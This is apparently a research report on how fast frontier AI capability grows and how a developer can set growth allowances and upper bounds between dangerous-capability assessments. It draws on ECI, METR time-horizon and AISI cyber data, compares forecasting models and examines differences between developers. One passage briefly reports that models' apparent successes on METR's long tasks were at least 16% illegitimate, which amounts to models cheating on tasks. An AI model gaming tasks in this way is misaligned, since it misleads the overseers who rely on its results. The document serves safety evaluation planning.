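Doublings also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take them 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A trend fitted from 2023 doesn't seem to exaggerate later growth, even though it includes 2023 and 2024, when frontier models passed through the easier range. From o3 (two hours, April 2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 (twelve hours, February 2026), the horizon doubled about every 115 days, a little faster than the fitted trend.

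### How well the tasks measure the newest models

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The data are therefore consistent with anything from almost no gain to a twelvefold gain, which makes them too imprecise to measure growth between the two models.

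A forecast by Cotra, who works at METR, also shows how a trend can mislead. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. Within two months, the central estimate was halfway to 24 hours.

As of August 2026, METR's published series had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and still shows exponential growth in some capabilities. The longer tasks should reduce the ceiling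 problem, but a developer that compares a new horizon with one from Time Horizon 1.1 will have the same problem with revised scores as with the ECI.

### From a doubling time to an allowance

If the horizon doubles every T days, then over d days it grows by

growth = 2^(d / T)

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 1.4x | 1.9x |
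| 158 days | slow end of the interval for models since 2023 | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 129 days | METR, models since 2023 | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 104 days | fast end of the same interval | 1.8x | 3.4x |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 2.0x | 4.2x |

The allowance here is a multiple, so the pass rule becomes

measured horizon × growth < threshold

Suppose a model has a time horizon of three hours on dangerous tasks, the threshold is ten hours, and the next assessment is six months away. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, the projected horizon at the next assessment is 8 hours and the model passes, but if it doubles every 104 days, the projection is 10.1 hours and the model fails. The uncertainty in METR's trend is therefore enough to change the result.

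The two general series agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to task length, and by that relation a rise of 7 ECI points corresponds to tasks about 2.5 to 3.1 times as long. METR's trend gives 2.7 times for the same six months. This is only weak confirmation, because the relation between capability and task length is itself fitted to time horizons.

### Cyber capability

Cyber has better public growth data than any other dangerous domain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has experts estimate or demonstrate how long hacking tasks take, much as METR does for software. It reports the 80% horizon and limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024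 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this is a new, faster trend.

AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks at the same 80% reliability. So until spring 2026, hacking ability was growing no faster than software ability in general. Over six months, the cyber horizon would have grown 2.4x and the software horizon 2.7x, and either rate would have given a reasonable allowance for growth between assessments.

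Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index built like the ECI. Both spring models were ahead of the index's linear trend since early 2025, Mythos Preview by 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 by 3 months (1 to 5). If a developer's last model had been exactly on that trend and its next one, six months later, was 7 months ahead, its cyber capability would have risen by 13 months' worth of trend growth in six months. An allowance for six months of trend growth would have covered less than half of that rise.

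The general index would not have shown this for GPT-5.5. Its ECI of 158.7 was about 1.5 points below the general trend for its release date, which put it a month behind on general capability while it was three months ahead on cyber, though both figures are uncertain. A developer should use a cyber series for a cyber threshold. It should also treat AISI's 4.7 months as the slow end of its range, because that estimate predates both models.

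Even within cyber, the series covers some skills better than others. Most of Epoch's benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The best models had already saturated every public benchmark Epoch could identify for finding new flaws in source code. Epoch also counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview, and the total in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. That increase can't be used as a capability growth rate, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search, and more searching finds more flaws even with the same model.

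### Biology and AI research

Nobody seems to have published a comparable series for biology, with a doubling time or yearly slope that a developer could adopt. Part of the reason must be that testing is slower and more expensive in biology. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, but finding out whether a model helps someone in a laboratory takes a trial with people.

The same difference also affects how fast biological capability is likely to be growing. Epoch AI found that the acceleration since the first reasoning models was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. It cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. METR, however, found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other domains, though from very different starting levels.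 This suggests that a developer can use another domain's growth rate more safely than its score.

For biology, the general ECI slope is a sensible default, though it is probably too steep for hands-on laboratory work, which would make the allowance too large. Using the old slope of 6 points a year instead would cut the allowance by more than half, based on a guess that reasoning models haven't helped much in biology. A developer can improve on the default by rerunning the same biology tests, with the same settings, on its last four or five models and checking whether their scores have risen faster or slower than expected from their ECI.

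There is plenty of data on automated AI research, but the data conflict. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would affect the headroom but not the allowance. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied, so an allowance based on the general trend would be too large. Results from METR's November tasks are consistent with Naam's findings. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

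Yet METR also concluded that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, so models can evidently speed up research while still being poor at the parts that need judgement. METR's software doubling time is the better guide for this threshold, because coding and running experiments are the parts of research that AI is already doing. Naam's figures are a reason to expect the resulting allowance to be somewhat larger than needed, but four months of data from one company is too little to justify reducing it.

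### Faults that bias the slope

When a benchmark saturates, better models stop getting better scores, the measured slope flattens and the allowance comes out too small. Mythos Preview looked about level with GPT-5.5 at first, because many early comparisons used benchmarks that both models had nearly maxed out and some used a weaker checkpoint. The gap became clear on harder tests that came out later. The highest achievable score can also be below 100%. ExploitGym, which contains 898 real vulnerabilities, estimates that only 60% to 70% of them allow the attack the benchmark requires. If the true limit is 65%, a model that scores 60% has already reached 92% of it, and a developer that assumes a limit of 100% will expect far more warning than it gets.

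Time horizons fail differently when a model solves nearly all the tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, so the tasks give no upper bound on what it can do. The estimated horizon can then rise sharply or barely change depending on a handful of runs. Since this can make the fitted slope too steep or too shallow, it is safest to leave such models out of the fit and treat the resulting slope as a minimum.

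Training aimed at benchmarks usually makes the allowance too large, because it raises scores more than broad ability. Cheating by models can also make it too large. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. A constant share of false successes would raise all the horizons together without changing the slope, but a share that grows with each model generation makes growth look faster than it is. For a cyber threshold, however, some of the gain from benchmark training is real, because that training often targets coding, which is closely related to hacking. A developer shouldn't discount that part of the gain.

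Changes in inference compute can bias the slope either way. Several of Epoch's record-setters are OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more compute on each answer. In August to October 2025 the extra compute added little, with GPT-5 Pro only 0.3 points above GPT-5, but by April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro was 3 points above GPT-5.5. Refitting Epoch's line to the records without any Pro versions lowers the slope from 14.2 to about 13.2 points a year. An allowance for new models that uses the full slope is therefore slightly too large, though the extra point still belongs in the rest of the buffer.

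A fixed limit on compute causes the reverse error, making growth look slower than it would be for an attacker with money to spend. AISI's limit is 2.5 million tokens, whereas its simulated network attacks allow up to 100 million, and AISI thinks scores would keep rising beyond that. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit lowers their scores more than those of older models. An allowance based on the capped trend is therefore too small.

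The last problem is that every public trend plots a model on its release date, although the developer had it earlier. If the delay is constant, it shifts the trend line later without changing its slope, but a developer that ignores the delay can still underestimate growth between assessments. Suppose it tests a model at release, two months after finishing it, and plans the next test in six months. By then it may have a model with eight months of further progress. At 14.2 points a year, that is 9.5 points, rather than the 7.1 it would expect from six months.

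If the delays between training and release are getting longer, the slope of the public trend is too shallow and the allowance is too small. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but Epoch's list of records omits it, going from GPT-5.5 Pro in late April to Claude Fable 5 in June. A model can also improve before it gets a new public name. AISI received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had finished before. If companies start releasing models sooner after training, the bias reverses, and the public trend will rise faster for a while than capability inside the companies.

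## From a trend to an upper bound

Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. From the trend of about 14 points a year, a developer planning its next assessment for 9 November would have expected the record to rise by about 6 points. The record rose by 11.5, to 174, so an allowance based on average growth would have covered only about half of the rise.

Growth will exceed even a perfectly estimated average about half the time. If half-yearly gains are independent, a developer that allows only for average growth has a 1 in 64 chance of getting through three years of half-yearly assessments without growth exceeding that allowance. It needs an upper bound that growth will rarely exceed, and to set one it has to estimate how far growth can stray from the trend.

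### Four sources of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty comes from error in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2 points. But the 13 record-setting reasoning models scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, probably because the top models share much of their error. The intervals widen with distance from GPT-5, one of the two models that fix the scale, from 3.6 points for GPT-5 Pro to 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. This would be expected if Epoch were unsure how far to stretch the top of the scale. Stretching it would move all the top models together, which would add little scatter but change the slope of the trend.

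Score errors also grow as benchmarks saturate. In a toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on one very hard set of mathematics problems determines a model's ECI score to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. In November 2026 Epoch changed its statistical method, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. But *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the new scores depend on how Epoch treats perfect results.

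The second source is scatter around the line, because some models really are better or worse than the trend for their release date. The third source is uncertainty in the slope. For the 13 reasoning records, the slope is 14.2 points a year with a standard error of 0.63, which gives a 90% range of 13.1 to 15.3.

The slope can also change. Epoch's slopes for non-reasoning and reasoning models differ by about 13 times that standard error. A line fitted only to reasoning models can't show how often such changes happen. Even with hindsight, their timing depends on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI sped up five months before the first reasoning models came out, while METR's time horizons sped up by 40% one month after the models' release.

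### The straight-line bound

The usual way to turn a fitted line into an upper bound is a regression prediction interval. It assumes that capability rises at a constant rate and that each new record lands a random distance above or below the line, with no effect on the next one. The upper bound for a future date x₀ is

bound = ŷ + k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the height of the line on that date, s is the standard deviation of the records around the line, n is the number of records, xᵢ are their dates and x̄ is the average date. The multiplier k depends on the exceedance probability. It comes from the Student t distribution, a bell curve whose wider tails account for estimating s from only a few records.

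Under the square root, the 1 represents the scatter of the new record, 1/n the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term the uncertainty in its slope. A common mistake is to drop the 1, which leaves only the uncertainty of the line. The result is a bound on where the average record would fall, but the developer needs a bound on the next one.

Epoch AI's 13 reasoning records run from o1-mini in September 2024, at 136.64, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at 162.48. A least-squares fit gives a slope of 14.18 points a year and an s of 1.16. The average date is in early September 2025, 1.18 years before 9 November 2026, and the squared distances of the 13 dates from it add up to 3.39. The root is therefore

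√(1 + 0.08 + 1.18² / 3.39) = 1.22

For a 5% exceedance probability, k is 1.80. The line reaches 167.9 on 9 November, so

bound = 167.9 + 1.80 × 1.16 × 1.22 = 170.4

That is 7.9 points above Claude Fable 5, and the actual record was 3.6 points above the bound. If the straight-line model were right, the chance of a score of 174 or more would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

### The random walk with drift

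The straight-line model treats every surprise as temporary. If a record lands 3 points above the line, the model expects the next one to fall back to it. In a random walk with drift, surprises are permanent:

next score = current score + drift + shock

The drift is the average gain, and the shock is a random amount. Each new model builds on the last, so a developer that discovers a better training method keeps the benefit, and later gains add to it.

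Two errors affect a forecast over a horizon t. One is the sum of the future shocks. If shocks over one year have a variance of s², shocks over t years have a variance of s²t. The other is the error in the drift, which the forecaster estimates from the total gain over an observation period T. That estimate has a variance of s²/T, and multiplying the drift by t multiplies its variance by t². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add:

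error variance = s²(t + t²/T)

The 13 records cover 635 days, or 1.74 years, and the score rose by 25.84 points, so the drift is 14.86 points a year. They contain 12 steps of unequal length. To estimate s, take the gain in each step, subtract the gain that the drift predicts, square the difference and divide it by the length of the step in years. The 12 results add up to 232.8. Dividing by 11 gives 21.2, and the square root is 4.60. (This s measures shocks that build up over time, so it isn't comparable with the 1.16 for the straight line.)

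From 9 June to 9 November is 153 days, or 0.42 years:

centre = 162.48 + 14.86 × 0.42 = 168.7

standard error = 4.60 × √(0.42 + 0.42² / 1.74) = 3.3

bound = 168.7 + 1.80 × 3.3 = 174.7

This bound is 12.2 points above Claude Fable 5, so the actual gain of 11.5 points falls just within it. Under the model, the chance of a score of 174 or more is about 7%.

Most of the error variance over five months comes from future shocks, and only about a fifth from uncertainty in the drift, so the spread of errors grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. Shortening the assessment interval from six months to three halves the expected gain but cuts the margin for surprises by only a third, from 6.6 points to 4.4.

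The two forecasting models also start from different places, which matters a great deal after a jump in scores. The line fitted in June reaches only about 175 by May 2027, so for an AI model that already scored 174 in November, it implies almost no growth in six months. Some of that model's lead over the line may be measurement error, but a developer takes a large risk if it counts on the next model falling back to the line. The developer should instead add growth to its own latest score.

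### How the random walk did on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived this error formula in *How predictable is technological progress?* and tested it on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They used the logarithm of cost, which falls in a roughly straight line when a technology improves exponentially.

They tested the formula on historical data. For each technology and year, they estimated the drift and the size of the shocks from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. This produced about 6,400 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

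The main reason was that a year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another, so the shocks didn't cancel out as quickly as independent ones would. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation, the formula matched the errors well over most horizons. At one and two years, the horizons closest to the time between assessments, the actual errors were still somewhat larger than predicted, though chance could explain the difference.

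They also found that the costs of technologies that improved faster fluctuated more, so a developer that raises its estimate of the growth rate should probably raise its estimate of the shocks too. Forecasts were more accurate when they used more years of data, at least up to 16, which is a reason not to discard older data whenever the latest few models look unusual. However, a developer that knows of a break in the trend has good reason to start from there.

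Capability scores are very different from the prices of goods like polystyrene, which Farmer and Lafond studied. They had yearly data and left out 13 technologies that weren't clearly improving, while the ECI records arrive at irregular intervals and cover less than two years. Their study gives good evidence for how forecast errors grow over time, but a developer has to use AI data to estimate the size of the shocks.

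A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with those based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. If the same is true of AI, agreement between a developer's compute forecast and its score trend offers little reassurance, since both could be too low.

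### What the back-test can show

The November result favours the random walk, but only just.

| Method | Centre for 9 November | 5% bound | Chance of 174 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 167.9 | 170.4 | under 0.1% |
| Epoch's line, with error in the scores | 167.9 | 173.9 | about 5% |
| Random walk with drift | 168.7 | 174.7 | about 7% |

The middle row comes from the band that Epoch AI publishes around its trend. Epoch recalculates all the scores 500 times from resampled benchmark data, fits a line to the records each time, and combines the 500 predictions. The centre is the same as for the straight line, but the bound is 3.5 points higher. Most of the straight line's failure therefore came from treating the scores as exact. The random walk accounts for score error less directly, through s, which increases when errors make the steps between records more uneven. A developer that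 uses either of the wider bounds shouldn't add a full separate margin for error in the same scores.

The random walk's success also depends on a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 came out 16 days apart and differ by 2.4 points, and this one step accounts for almost a third of the variance. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro lowers the bound to 173.7, slightly below the actual record.

The steps also don't look much like a random walk. Large gains tended to be followed by small ones, and the correlation between one step's surprise and the next was about −0.5. Independent scatter around a fixed line would produce roughly that correlation, while a random walk would produce no correlation. Farmer and Lafond found a positive correlation in other technologies. Twelve steps are too few to be sure, but it's quite possible that the straight line described the past better, and that the random walk did better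 in November because it left more room for a change that neither model includes.

Revisions to the scores are as large as the differences between the methods. ProPakistani reported in June that Epoch had given Claude Fable 5 a score of 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160. By September these had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. Using the June scores for these two models in the random walk, and the September scores for all other models, lowers the bound to about 172.7. A developer making the forecast in June would have seen the record exceed that bound.

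The record before November's shows the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). For that date the straight line gives a bound of 167.7 and the random walk about 170. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch first scored the model at 166, which is below both bounds. By November its score was 169, above the straight-line bound. Claude Fable 5.1's score also changed, from 164 in Lee's analysis to 166 in Mantell and Stewart's (2026) newsletter of 23 October, *The Epoch Brief*.

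The November score of 174 also comes from Epoch's new statistical method, while the forecast uses scores from the old one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the switch changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. That is more than the 0.7 points by which the random walk's bound exceeded the record.

9 November is a harsh test date because a surprisingly strong model came out that day. Developers schedule assessments by calendar, so their dates will more often fall between record scores. One outcome on a date chosen for its surprise can't show that a 5% bound fails 5% of the time, but it does show that the simple straight-line bound was too narrow, since even revisions to a score can be larger than that bound's 2.5-point margin.

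### Whether a different curve would have helped

A straight line may be the wrong shape for the trend. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight shapes on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine-learning problems in WeirdML. The shapes included one straight line for the whole period, a line with a bend, a quadratic, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which heads towards infinity at a finite date.

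Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months, which is close to the figure needed to set an allowance. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

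Some of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. This complicates setting an allowance, because two straight lines imply that growth will continue at its current pace, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that the next six months will bring more growth than the last six.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, with no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. If a dangerous task is more like WeirdML than like ordinary programming, an allowance based on the ECI could be too large.

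The two-line model also benefits from hindsight. Epoch knew that reasoning models had changed the trend and could sort the data accordingly, which someone fitting a line in August 2024 could not have done because they had no reasoning models to sort. The good predictions are a reason to use the reasoning trend now, but they don't measure how well anyone could predict the next break.

### Leaving room for a break

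A developer can mix two forecasts, one in which the current trend continues and one in which growth speeds up, but it has to assign a probability to the speed-up. Epoch's two trends, from March 2023 to June 2026, contain one clear break, which suggests about a 12% chance of another in any five months. If a developer in June had assumed a 12% chance of growth doubling immediately and an 88% chance of the straight-line forecast, the 5% bound would have risen from 170.4 to about 174.2, enough to cover the November record.

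The result depends heavily on that 12%. With a 4% chance of a break, the bound would have been only about 171.5, because the developer could ignore the faster case almost completely and still stay within its 5% limit. One past break isn't enough to show which figure is right. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, seeing one in just over three years is consistent with rates from less than one a century to more than one a year. There may also be specific reasons to expect another break, such as AI systems speeding up AI research, that the past frequency doesn't reflect.

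Another approach is to keep one trend and use a distribution with heavier tails, which makes large surprises more likely. Using a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom instead of 11 raises the random walk's November bound from 174.7 to 176.5. It raises the straight line's bound only from 170.4 to 171.2, because the data scatter so little around the line. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors, even though their data included several breaks in trend. But the shocks in their data already varied a good deal from year to year, which helps protect a forecast against surprises, and a developer with two years of unusually smooth data has less of that protection.

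The simplest option is a stress case that assumes the largest past jump will repeat. On 11 September 2024, the best ECI score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. The next day OpenAI released o1-mini, and by 17 December o1 had reached 142.7. This 12.7-point gain is the largest in any 153-day period in the data from March 2023 to June 2026. Adding it to Claude Fable 5's score gives an upper bound of 175.2, which would have covered the November record without any curve fitting.

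A stress case doesn't come with a probability that growth will exceed it, and it is a weaker bound than it looks because the data contain only seven full 153-day periods. If growth in each period comes from the same distribution, the next period has a 1 in 8 chance of exceeding all seven. The developer should also take the jump from a series that matches its threshold. For cyberattacks, that would be the jump to Claude Mythos Preview.

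All of these adjustments still require judgement, but they make it explicit. If a developer's report states a "12% chance of doubled growth", a regulator can dispute that specific estimate. Combining two adjustments requires some care, since a random walk with heavy tails and a separate chance of a break would count much of the same risk twice.

### Choosing the exceedance probability

The right exceedance probability depends on how much worse an overshoot is than an unnecessary precaution. Suppose that each point of growth beyond the allowance does 19 times as much harm as each point of unused allowance costs. The allowance with the lowest expected cost is then the one that growth exceeds with probability

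1 / (1 + 19) = 5%

With a ratio of 99, it would be 1%. These harms are hard to quantify, especially for something like a pathogen, where the harm may jump once a model crosses the threshold. But a developer can also use the formula to work backward from the percentage it chose. Choosing 10% implies that a point of overshoot is only nine times as bad as a point of wasted margin, and the developer can ask whether it believes that.

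The probability also applies to every interval. If intervals are independent and each has a 5% chance of an overshoot, a developer that tests twice a year has a 26% chance of at least one overshoot in three years. With a 1% chance per interval, the figure is 6%. Real intervals aren't independent, because a lasting acceleration would produce several overshoots in a row until the developer revised its estimate of the growth rate. An overshoot doesn't always mean that a model has crossed the threshold, since the model may have started further below the threshold than the allowance required.

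For a severe risk, a developer might reasonably want a 1% bound. The formulas will produce one, but the answer depends mostly on which formula it picks:

| Exceedance probability | Straight line | Random walk | Random walk with heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 169.8 | 173.2 | 174.1 |
| 5% | 170.4 | 174.7 | 176.5 |
| 1% | 171.7 | 177.7 | 183.8 |

These bounds for 9 November are all calculated from the same 13 records. They differ by about 4 points at 10% and by 12 points at 1%, which is most of a year's growth. The records contain no examples of a 1-in-100 surprise, so they can't show which bound is right, and the 1% figures come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution.

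If a new record's distance from the line comes from the same distribution as the 13 earlier ones, it has a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, of landing further above the line than all of them. The largest earlier distance above the line is therefore a rough estimate of the bound that a new record has a 7% chance of exceeding, but 13 observations are too few to estimate a bound for rarer jumps. Before November, the largest distance above the line was 1.6 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 landed 6 points above it.

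Past success is also weak evidence that a bound is reliable. If a developer's bound had held in 13 assessments, the true probability of capability exceeding it could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that this probability was below 1%, the bound would have to hold 299 times in a row, which would take about 150 years of six-monthly tests.

A developer can support a bound of 5% or 10% with the existing data if it uses the wider methods and says which one it chose. If it wants more protection, it is more honest to add a stated number of points for a stress case than to call the result a 1% bound. It can also shorten the interval or put stronger safeguards in place early, neither of which requires knowing the shape of the tail.

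## Whether growth rates transfer between developers and model families

A bound on the frontier's growth may not hold for an individual developer, but a developer has few models from which to estimate its own growth rate. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, which runs to 13 August 2026, Google has beaten its own best score only five times since its first reasoning model. The frontier trend is based on 13 record scores, but they come from three companies that use different methods and scale up at different times.

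The frontier trend also mostly reflects OpenAI's models rather than the industry as a whole. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records, Google two and Anthropic one. As a result, OpenAI's own best scores rise at nearly the same rate as the frontier, 14.1 points a year compared with 14.2.

### Pauses and jumps

The frontier record can keep rising while a particular developer's best score stays the same. The longest gap between the 13 frontier records was 104 days. Google went 166 days in 2025 without improving on its best score, then gained 7.2 points at once with Gemini 3 Pro. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it went another 175 days without an improvement.

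A developer that is behind can also grow faster than the frontier for a while:

developer's gain = frontier's gain + reduction in the developer's gap

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Anthropic's best model was 5.6 points behind it. By 9 June 2026, the frontier had risen 12.5 points and Anthropic held the record with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's best score had therefore risen 18.0 points, or 21.5 points a year, compared with 14.9 for the frontier. An allowance based on the frontier trend would have been too small for Anthropic throughout that period, even though the trend was accurate.

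A developer behind the frontier can make a cautious estimate of how far its capability could rise by adding its whole gap to the frontier's expected growth. If it is 7 points behind and the frontier gains 7 points in six months, it would gain 14 by catching up completely. It could gain even more by overtaking the leader, as Anthropic did.

### Growth by developer

The quickest way to estimate a developer's growth rate is to divide the capability gain between two of its best models by the time between them, but the result depends heavily on which two models are used.

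| Developer | First and last model | Points a year | With one endpoint changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 16 | 14, starting from o1 (December 2024) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 16 | 13, ending with Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 11 | 17, starting from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) |
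| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025) to V4-Pro (April 2026) | 8 | 10, ending with the updated V4 Pro (August 2026) |

Anthropic's rate falls by a fifth if the calculation stops 12 days earlier. Google's can be 11 or 17, and it is 9 if the calculation runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. With this method, a developer could raise or lower its rate considerably by choosing convenient endpoints.

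Fitting a line through all of a developer's personal bests makes better use of the data. The next table shows these fits from each developer's first reasoning model to August 2026. The standard errors are somewhat too small because they don't include the uncertainty in Epoch's scores.

| Developer | Models | Slope (standard error) | Scatter around the line | Largest single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
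| OpenAI | 10 | 14.1 (0.8) | 1.3 | 6.0 points, o1-mini to o1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 15.5 (1.5) | 1.9 | 5.0 points, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 |
| Google | 6 | 12.4 (2.2) | 3.0 | 8.4 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 9.7 (0.8) | 1.2 | 5.1 points, V4-Pro to the July 2026 V4 Flash |

The slopes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too uncertain to rank. DeepSeek's slope is clearly lower than OpenAI's, though DeepSeek gained 5.9 points between April and August 2026, a rate of almost 20 points a year.

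Developers differ more in the size of their steps between models than in their growth rates. Google's largest step was 8.4 points in 69 days, compared with 2.3 points on its fitted trend. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was 5 points in 73 days, compared with about 3 on Anthropic's trend. Anthropic's and Google's models also scatter more widely around their own trend lines (standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.0 points) than the frontier records do around theirs (1.2 points). A developer that uses the frontier's scatter to calculate an upper bound will therefore probably get one that is too low.

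### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, a private version of the ECI built partly on Anthropic's internal data. The AECI uses the same kind of statistical model as Epoch's index and covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

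Anthropic looks for acceleration by splitting the models that advanced its own frontier at a breakpoint and fitting a line to each part. The *slope ratio* is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models served as the breakpoint. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6.

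Anthropic tested how stable the ratio was by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as of each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like an acceleration when it came out. It remained most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

Anthropic concluded that the trend had steepened, but not because AI was speeding up its research. The staff involved said that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without much help from the AI models of the time. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Several early claims that the model had made major discoveries also turned out to be overstated.

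### Eight months of progress in two

Multiplying the ratio of 4.3 by the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would suggest that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months, though that inference may be wrong. If that pace continued, a six-month allowance would have to cover about 34 points.

But the steepest slope depends almost entirely on the gap between two models, so it is very sensitive to their dates. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. Dating Mythos Preview from then would make the slope several times steeper for the same gain in capability.

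The height of the jump is more informative. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight models that had advanced its frontier up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. It came two months after Opus 4.6, so the jump was worth about seven months of progress at the line's rate, slightly less than the slope ratio suggests.

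Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, is a test of whether the faster rate of 67.4 points a year applied to Anthropic's other models. At that rate, it would have scored about 13 points more than Opus 4.6, which was ten weeks older. The old rate implied a gain of 2.6 points. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal range of error. The Opus models had continued at their usual pace, and Mythos Preview was a jump to a higher level.

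This test can't show whether Mythos Preview would speed up the development of later models, since Opus 4.7 came too soon to benefit much. The later system cards are more useful for that:

| Model, in order of release | AECI | 95% interval | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | 5.8 points above the old line when first measured |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | not given | on the old line |
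| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | not given | on the old line |
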